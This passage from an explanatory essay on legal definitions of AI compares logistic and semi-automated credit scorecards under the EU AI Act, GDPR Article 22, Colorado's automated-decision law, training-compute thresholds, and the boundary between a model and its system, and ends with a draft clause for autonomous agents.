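where z is a constant plus a weighted sum of the applicant's weights of evidence. The researchers converted the result into points so that every 20 points doubled the odds of avoiding default. On the semi-automated scorecard, someone with no payments that were 30 to 59 days late gets 8 points, and someone with two or more loses 28. The difference of 36 points multiplies the odds by 2^(36/20), or about 3.5.

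| | Semi-automated scorecard | Manual scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | Set by a decision-tree program (Level 3a) | Set by people (Level 0) |
| Features | Chosen by an automated procedure (Level 2) | Chosen by people |
| Weights | Fitted by logistic regression (Level 1) | Fitted by logistic regression (Level 1) |
| Overall level | 3a | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.8517 | 0.8502 |
| Average precision | 0.3737 | 0.3602 |

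AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a scorecard ranks people. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a riskier score than a randomly chosen good borrower. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The ten loans form 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of a defaulter and a good borrower. The defaulter has the higher debt-to-income ratio in 19 of them, so ranking by that ratio gives an AUROC of 19/21, or 0.90. The gap between the two scorecards is 15 more correctly ordered pairs in every 10,000.

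Average precision gives more weight to the risky end of the list. One goes down the list from the riskiest borrower and, at each defaulter, calculates the share of people so far who have defaulted. For the ten loans, these shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, which average 0.81.

This measure is more informative when defaults are rare. Only 6.7% of borrowers in the training data defaulted, so a program that approved everyone would be right about 93% of the time but useless. A list in random order would have an average precision of about 0.07, and both scorecards achieve more than five times that. The semi-automated scorecard does slightly better on both measures, but the figures come from a single split of one data set, so chance may explain some of the difference.

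### Why similar scorecards may have different duties

Poretschkin and Naeven classify a system by its highest-level component. The semi-automated scorecard reaches Level 3a because of its decision trees and should count as AI. The manual scorecard is at Level 1 and may not count as AI.

Both scorecards would serve a purpose on the Act's high-risk list. According to DLA Piper (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines treat assessing creditworthiness and establishing a credit score as separate uses, and a high-risk system can be intended for one or both. A lender using the semi-automated scorecard would therefore have to meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027, while a lender using the manual one might have no such duties under the Act.

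But the two methods produced identical ranges for all three features that count late payments. An applicant with one payment 30 to 59 days late loses 13 points on one scorecard and 14 on the other.

Both scorecards were built from the same records. The people who built the manual one repeatedly adjusted its ranges to separate good borrowers from defaulters, which is roughly what the decision tree did. This weakens the argument that the distinction is justified because the data shaped more of the semi-automated scorecard, so errors in the records could do more damage. The argument is stronger for systems with hundreds of features, where people could not check every combination by hand.

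The Commission's performance test might give the opposite result. The manual scorecard performs nearly as well as the semi-automated one. If the manual scorecard counts as a "basic statistical learning rule", a lender could argue that paragraph 49 excludes both, even though a program built much of the semi-automated scorecard from data.

Human changes can also affect the level. Poretschkin and Naeven think that an expert who merges two similar income ranges leaves the scorecard at Level 3a, because the rest of the structure still comes from the data. If experts discard the program's boundaries and set their own, the binning loses its capability to infer. This leaves a loophole, because a lender could run the decision tree, look at its suggested boundary of 3,332.5 and enter 3,300 instead.

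The study's most useful lesson is to examine the whole workflow. An inspector who looked only at the final logistic regression would put both scorecards at Level 1. Someone who looked only at the decision tree might decide it was not an AI system, because the tree alone produces no prediction or decision about a borrower.

### What regulators and courts have decided

Regulators have not settled whether the Act covers regression. In November 2025, Singh and colleagues noted in the European Central Bank's supervision newsletter that it was still unclear whether the Act treats logistic regression as AI. In its *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026), the bank asked for linear and logistic regression to be expressly excluded from high-risk AI when lenders use them for credit scoring. It proposed changing both the Act and the Commission's guidelines, which suggests that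 paragraph 42 is unclear.

The ECB argues that these models have a small, stable set of parameters whose effects anyone can check with standard statistical tools, and that banking supervisors already examine the models closely. This argument, like AFME's similar one, supports lighter duties but does not show that regression cannot infer.

The proposed exclusion would also apply only to regression used by itself. The ECB wants a full assessment when a regression is part of a more complex AI system, so the exclusion would probably exempt the manual scorecard but not the semi-automated one. The July 2026 amendment did not change the definition of an AI system.

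The EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have interpreted Article 3(1) by early December 2026, although one Bulgarian court has asked it about the Act several times. In November 2024, the Sofia District Court asked about invoices that a phone company had generated automatically. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions, including whether a customer has the right to know which algorithm calculated the bill. None is directly about whether the billing software is AI, although a program that adds up subscription fees looks much like the payroll program. The Sofia court made another reference in a case between the same parties in July 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) records that the Court of Justice rejected it that December as manifestly inadmissible because it gave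 too little information.

A more promising case from Sofia was still pending in August 2026. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* describes a dispute between two insurers in which an expert witness used software to prepare a report. The first question is whether a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" can be a high-risk AI system. The judges could use it to explain whether automated outcomes are enough to make software AI. They could also avoid the issue, because the relevant entry on the high-risk list covers systems used by or for a judicial authority, and an expert witness arguably isn't a judicial authority and doesn't act for one.

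Until there is a ruling, the cautious assumption depends on what a provider wants. A lender should assume that its regression is an AI system, because otherwise it risks breaking the high-risk rules. The city with the permit scores should be more careful about assuming this, because it wants to use the Act's permission to process data on ethnicity. If its regression turns out not to be an AI system, that permission will never have applied.

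### Seven systems compared

The table applies Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent literally, along with the machine-learning clause drafted earlier and the EU test. It assumes people wrote all the rules for the thermostat, the chess program and the expert system. If a thermostat learned a household's routine, or a chess program tuned its scoring formula on past games, its answer under the machine-learning clause would change to yes.

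| System | Agent definition | Machine-learning definition | EU test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, it senses the temperature and switches the heating | No | No, it only applies a fixed rule |
| Spreadsheet formula that adds up a column | Uncertain: one can describe it as an agent, like a pocket calculator, but this explains little | No | No, this is basic data processing |
| Minimax chess program | Yes, it receives a position and chooses a move | No | Uncertain: paragraph 48 excludes it, but paragraph 39 lists search as an AI technique |
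| Medical expert system | Yes, it receives symptoms and displays a diagnosis | No | Uncertain: probably yes if it resembles MYCIN, but paragraph 55 mentions non-AI expert systems |
| Logistic credit score | Yes, it receives an application and displays a score | Yes, a computer fitted the weights | Uncertain at Level 1; yes if a program also built the ranges from data |
| Spam filter trained on labelled e-mails | Yes, it receives messages and sorts them | Yes | Yes, the Commission uses it as an example |
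| Language model in a chatbot | Yes, it receives text and writes a reply | Yes | Yes for the chatbot; separate rules apply to the model if it is general-purpose |

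## Setting scope by use, training compute or autonomous action

It is still unclear whether a logistic credit score is an AI system under the EU's definition, but any lender can say what the score is for and how its staff built it. Schuett thinks laws should use facts of this kind to set their scope, not the term "AI". A legislature would name the cause of the risk, which might be a technique such as reinforcement learning, an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as moving physical objects.

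Schuett rates all three against the six requirements for a legal definition. "Yes" in the table means that kind of definition meets the requirement.

| Requirement | "AI" | Technique | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
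| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Definitions based on applications avoid over-inclusiveness because legislators often want to regulate one particular use. Definitions based on capabilities are less selective. An industrial robot and a vending machine can both move objects, but they pose very different risks. Defining scope by application, capability or technique does not avoid under-inclusiveness. Systems with the same use can still differ in risk, for example because they rely on different techniques.

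The "yes" ratings for precision seem too generous. Schuett says that defining applications is familiar in law, yet under Local Law 144 one percentage point in the weight of a score can determine whether an employer needs an audit. Definitions based on techniques can also be imprecise. Schuett suggests that a recruiting system based on simple statistics is less risky than one based on supervised learning, but a logistic regression trained on labelled examples of past hiring decisions belongs in both groups.

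### Combining a technique with a use

Schuett's example of a combined test covers facial recognition for law enforcement "based on supervised learning". It would exclude a phone that recognises its owner's face, because that is not law enforcement. It would also exclude a police program that compares distances between facial features using a hand-written formula, because the program did not learn from labelled photographs.

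Each extra condition can only remove systems from a law, so adding conditions spares more harmless systems but may also miss more harmful ones. If a law covered only networks trained on labelled photographs, a supplier could train its network on unlabelled ones and argue that the law did not apply. Such a condition on technique makes sense if legislators are worried about racial bias that a system learns from unrepresentative photographs. If they want to stop police from identifying everyone at a demonstration, it only creates a loophole, because the protesters lose their anonymity however the software works.

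Schuett responds to the objection that courts can handle vague terms by arguing that "AI" is unusually vague and that judges would face the same problem. Some scholars even think judges would define AI better than legislators. Schuett does not dispute this and attributes the disagreement to legal tradition, since civil-law lawyers expect statutes to contain definitions, while common-law lawyers are used to courts supplying them. But judges can develop a definition only when suitable cases reach them. Lenders in the EU, for example, are still waiting for a ruling on whether regression counts as AI.

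The AI Act may be a partial counterexample, because it uses a single definition of AI. Schuett wrote of the 2021 proposal that the term was an "empty shell" and that the substance was in the lists of techniques and high-risk uses. That was fair at the time, but negotiators later deleted the list of techniques, and the definition now helps determine, for example, whether the high-risk rules apply to the manual credit scorecard.

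### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already contains a rule that is based on use and effect and does not mention AI or learning. Article 22, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

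Schuett quotes the European data protection authorities, who define a legal effect as any impact on a person's legal status or rights. They define a similarly significant effect as an equivalent impact on the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, such as their finances or their access to health care, jobs or education.

This test treats both banks with the 0.40 cutoff the same way. If their software refuses a loan with no person involved, the applicant has the same rights whether a program derived the cutoff from ten old loans or a manager made it up. A European version of Robodebt would probably have met the test too, because the software produced a debt.

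Three exceptions allow such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person get a human involved, express their point of view and contest the decision. The contract exception could apply to many lenders, so in practice applicants often get a right to have the decision reviewed.

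The main weakness of Article 22 is the word "solely". If a loan officer considers each score and makes the decision, the article does not apply, even if the decision nearly always matches the score. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to banks. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The article can therefore still apply to a credit agency when someone at a bank signs the refusal. How strongly the lender must draw on the score remains a question of degree, as is the weight of a score under New York's hiring law.

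In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, while keeping the word "solely". Under the proposal, a company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision instead.

### Colorado's law after 2026

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 defined AI using the OECD's wording and was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that, according to the National Law Review, avoids the term "artificial intelligence". Most of the new law's duties begin on 1 January 2027.

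Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead. The term covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses "to make, guide, or assist a decision" about an individual. Taken alone, this is nearly as broad as New York City's first definition. Two further conditions narrow it:

- the decision must be "consequential", which means that it affects a person's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services, or the terms on which they get them;
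- the technology must "materially influence" the decision, which means that its output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people.

This law covers the whole hiring program from the earlier example. It also covers the program's hand-written rule against gaps in employment, even if a company sells that rule separately, because the rule classifies applicants and determines who remains under consideration. The law probably also covers a learned score that counts for 40% of an applicant's marks, although Local Law 144 would not cover that score if an interview counted for just as much.

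It is less clear how small a factor can be and still count. Colorado's attorney general published draft rules in August 2026 and asked for comments on a low and a high threshold, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*). A score worth 5% of the marks might count under the low threshold but not the high one. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on the rules for 26 October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

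Colorado's statute excludes calculators, databases and spellcheckers by name. It also excludes spreadsheets, but only if they "require human analysis" and do not use machine learning. An admissions office that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by average exam mark and then reads their files can probably rely on this exclusion. If the office admits the top 200 names without reading the files, the spreadsheet requires little analysis, and the exclusion arguably fails. If the office uses the spreadsheet to fit a regression that predicts applicants' grades, the exclusion also depends on whether regression is machine learning. The statute therefore still requires a decision about what counts as machine learning, but now only for spreadsheets.

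Another exclusion covers chatbots that nobody markets, configures or intends for consequential decisions, if a usage policy also forbids that use. An employer that asks a general chatbot to rank CVs cannot rely on this exclusion, because the employer intends that use. The chatbot's developer probably does not have to provide documentation for it, since that duty depends on what developers market or license their products for.

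The exclusion for fraud prevention is more worrying, because a welfare agency could argue that a program like Robodebt detects false claims and is therefore not covered by the law. A deployer must also be a "person doing business in Colorado", and the agency could argue that it is not one, although the law covers decisions about eligibility for public benefits.

Companies must tell people in advance that they use covered technology. After an adverse decision, they have 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. People can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the result, must look at the relevant evidence and must not "default to the system output". These requirements answer one objection to Bryson's test, that an employee might approve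 every recommendation on a screen. Under the GDPR a company may try to stay outside Article 22 by adding a human reviewer, but in Colorado adding one does not by itself take a system outside the law.

Developers must describe the categories of data they used to train the technology, a duty that in practice applies only to learned systems because hand-written filters have no training data. Colorado could include this duty without limiting the whole law to machine learning. *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an official summary from the Colorado General Assembly, adds that only the attorney general can enforce the act and must, until 2030, give companies 60 days to fix a violation where a fix is possible.

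### Training compute

Laws on the most powerful models cannot easily define their scope by use, because one model can write poems, screen job applicants and help with a cyberattack. Legislators have instead defined it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers.

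Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk, based on factors such as its size, training data and number of users.

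The American laws set a higher threshold and combine it with the size of the company.

| Law | Training compute | Other condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The model must be general-purpose |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Training cost of more than $100 million |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Main duties only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
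| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also targets large developers, requiring them to disclose risks and undergo independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026).

Developers of language models can estimate training compute with a short formula:

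C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

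6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and falls below the EU's threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same text, the result is

6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is above the European threshold but below the American one. At 15 trillion tokens, a model crosses the EU's line at about 111 billion parameters and California's at about 1.1 trillion. The smaller model could also cross the EU's line without getting any bigger, if its developers trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

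Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, in which case N counts only the parameters used. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly half the figure for the 70-billion-parameter model.

### Why a compute test presupposes machine learning

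A training-compute test covers only trained systems. MYCIN's developers wrote its rules by hand, so its training compute would be zero however many rules they added. A minimax chess program may perform an enormous number of operations during a game, but none of them are training.

California's SB 53 and the AI Act have in effect adopted a machine-learning definition for duties that depend on 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations of training, even though both describe AI more broadly elsewhere. SB 53 uses wording from the OECD that might cover a hand-written expert system, and the AI Act expressly recognises logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

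The same threshold makes the dispute over whether regression "infers" irrelevant. Fitting a logistic regression with ten features to 105,000 borrowers takes perhaps a billion operations, while training a model at the EU's threshold takes about ten million billion times as many.

### Criticisms of the compute test

Weitzel sees two advantages in a quantitative definition. It gives developers a clear line, and it applies to models, which avoids arguments about where a system ends. But he thinks legislators are bad at predicting which quantity will correlate with a model's power.

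One of his examples is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that improved mainly by doing more computation after a user asked a question. Developers then applied the technique to smaller models. A law that counts only training compute might miss a small model that becomes highly capable by doing more computation on each question. A defender of such a law could reply that o1 was also trained, with reinforcement learning, to use this extra computation, and that this training counts towards the total. That answers the objection only in part, because the computation after each question still does not count.

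Progress in training methods creates a similar problem. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed several leading models when it appeared in December 2024, yet by the estimate above it used only a third of the compute in the EU's threshold. Weitzel emphasises its cost, which DeepSeek put at about $5.6 million. That is about 94% less than the $100 million threshold in SB 1047, which California's legislature had passed only months earlier. The comparison exaggerates the fall in cost, because DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. But DeepSeek-V3 still shows that a threshold in dollars goes out of date quickly, and that one in FLOP can too.

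Defenders of the compute threshold usually reply that it is only a first filter. Regulators can change it, and the EU can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. Weitzel doubts that even a regulator with these powers could keep up. He may be right about the list of factors, but changing a single number is much easier than rewriting a definition of AI. The harder problem is political, because companies brought in by a lower threshold will object, and raising it looks like deregulation.

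Developers can also stay below a training compute threshold through distillation, in which they train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model may gain much of the large one's ability with little training of its own. New York's legislature anticipated this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

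Weitzel also asks how anyone would verify the figures, and says some people suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs. Compute is easier to check than cost, because there are two independent ways to estimate it. Besides using the formula, an inspector can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the training time. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and are busy 40% of the time perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in total. They reach 10²⁵ operations after 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. If a developer with these chips reports a three-month training run and 10²⁴ FLOP, the reported figures are inconsistent.

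His objection about models that never stop learning is stronger. Such a model has no final total of training compute, so it might cross the threshold two years after release. A law can count all training compute so far and apply from the day the model crosses the threshold, but the developer then has to keep counting.

Developers can also calculate compute before they train a model, so they know whether the law will apply and can prepare. Tests of ability lack this advantage, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

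### When duties attach to the model

A compute threshold applies to a model, so the law has to define what counts as part of the model. Sun and colleagues define a model as its trained parameters plus its architecture. They apply this definition to the parts of a chatbot and get mostly clear results.

| Component | Model or rest of the system |
|---|---|
| Trained weights | Model |
| A small add-on that developers train to adjust the weights | Model |
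| The exact sequence of calculations that uses the weights | Model |
| Standing instructions that the developer writes for the chatbot | Rest of the system |
| A database that the chatbot searches for documents | Rest of the system |
| The setting that makes answers more or less random | Rest of the system |
| A filter that blocks harmful answers | Rest of the system, though a trained filter has parameters of its own |

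The boundary between a model and a system affects who owes a duty. Suppose a law firm licenses a general-purpose model and connects it to a database of judgments. Under this definition, the firm has built a new system but has not changed the model, so the duties for model providers stay with the company that trained it. If the firm instead trains the model further on its own files, it has changed the model and may become the provider of a new one.

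Under the Commission's guideline, a modification may create a new model if it uses at least a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Hardly any law firm would come close. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour, even if it is a reasonable measure of how much work went into the model. Sun and colleagues point out that a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards. Someone who did this with 10²⁰ FLOP would make the model much more dangerous while using less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute in the guideline.

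The boundary also affects which data a regulator can reach. Sun and colleagues treat training data as part of the model, and documents that the product looks up during use as part of the system. The law firm can delete a person's address from its database, but if the model learned the address during training, the firm can only filter the answers, and the duty to do more has to fall on the company that trained the model.

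A dispute over Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition, shows how separating a model from the system around it can weaken a remedy. By 2024 Clearview had collected more than 50 billion pictures of faces and converted them into numerical "faceprints". A settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union restricted access to the faceprint database, which is part of the system in Sun and colleagues' terms, but did not restrict the recognition algorithm, which is the model. Clearview could therefore still sell the algorithm without the database in much of the United States. Regulators in the EU, Canada and Australia treated the faceprints themselves as personal data and acted against the whole service.

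Companies can blur the boundary between models and systems by selling a model with its filters and calling the package a "model". Sun and colleagues argue that this should not change anyone's legal status, since a company that sells a package containing a model still provides a model. They also note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists filters among the suitable ways to reduce a model's risks. Model providers may therefore have to build parts of a system to meet their duties.

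This definition of a model works only for neural networks. MYCIN has no trained parameters, so under this definition it has no model, and a law that put all its duties on models would not cover it. Sun and colleagues also define a model more broadly, as the "reasoning or knowledge core" of a system, which would include MYCIN's rules. They intend this broader definition as a guide for revising the narrower one. A drafter who wants to cover expert systems would need more than the narrower definition.

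### What the textbook adds for language-model agents

None of these tests directly assesses whether software acts on its own. Developers now connect language models to web browsers, e-mail accounts and payment systems, and give the models goals such as "book me a trip to Lisbon for under €400". The resulting agent searches for flights, compares them, fills in forms and pays.

A use-based law may not cover this agent because the agent acts for a person rather than making decisions about people. A compute test may not cover it either, because the model inside it may have been trained with well under 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers can make the agent more capable by adding tools, which requires no training.

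Sun and colleagues describe AI agents as interacting with an environment, keeping a memory from one step to the next and choosing actions to pursue goals. They class agents as systems because a model alone produces only outputs, and other components carry out the actions. The travel agent's model might generate the words "buy ticket 3", which a separate program turns into a payment.

Russell and Norvig's theory is helpful here because it includes the feedback that the OECD left out. The travel agent sees the result of each action and uses it to choose the next one. If a payment fails, it may try another card or another airline. Small errors can build up over a series of actions before anyone notices, and checking a single output will not reveal them.

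The theory also helps settle whether an agent's tools belong to the system, which Sun and colleagues leave open. In the textbook, sensors and actuators are part of the agent, and whatever they act on is the environment. The program that submits the payment is an actuator, so it belongs to the agent, while the airline's website is part of the environment. A developer could then be responsible for which tools it connects and what they are allowed to do, but not for how the airline runs its website.

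But "agent" works no better as a legal category for these products than for AI in general, because it includes thermostats. US law has had a similarly broad definition since 2000, when the federal E-SIGN Act on electronic contracts defined an "electronic agent". The definition covers any program used to initiate an action or respond to electronic records without a person reviewing it at the time, which includes an ordinary online checkout. This breadth is harmless in the act, which mainly provides that a contract is not invalid just because such a program helped to make it. The same definition would be a bad basis for a duty to test or register software.

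Schuett's capabilities suggest how to narrow it. Schuett compares a virtual assistant that reminds people of birthdays with one that can buy things, and points out that the second has a very different risk profile. A drafter could combine the textbook's feedback loop with a list of actions:

> "Autonomous-action system" means a machine-based system designed to pursue an objective through a series of actions, using the results of earlier actions to choose later ones, and able to do any of the following without a person first approving that action: (a) spend money or enter into a contract; (b) change or delete another person's records; or (c) operate equipment in a way that could injure someone.

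The clause covers the travel agent if it can pay without asking for approval, but not a chatbot that only answers questions, however much compute its developers used to train it. An ordinary thermostat has the feedback loop but probably can't do anything on the list. The clause does not cover Robodebt, because it applied the same calculation to each person and did not choose later actions based on earlier ones, so the clause cannot replace a law on automated decisions.

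The clause also covers hand-written software, such as a program that trades shares by fixed rules. In August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes after a faulty update to its trading software. Old code kept sending orders because it no longer registered that earlier ones had gone through. A machine-learning definition would not have covered this program. Without the words "designed to", Knight could have argued that the clause did not cover it either, because the program was not using the results of earlier actions when it did the damage.

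"Before a person approves that action" refers to autonomy in the legal sense, not the textbook's, because where an agent's knowledge came from makes no difference to someone whose files it has deleted. But a user who tires of confirming every purchase may click "always allow", and a developer could then claim that a person had approved everything. The words "that action" are meant to exclude such blanket permission. They also let a developer take a product outside the clause by making it ask each time, which is arguably what a legislature would want, provided that users read what they approve.
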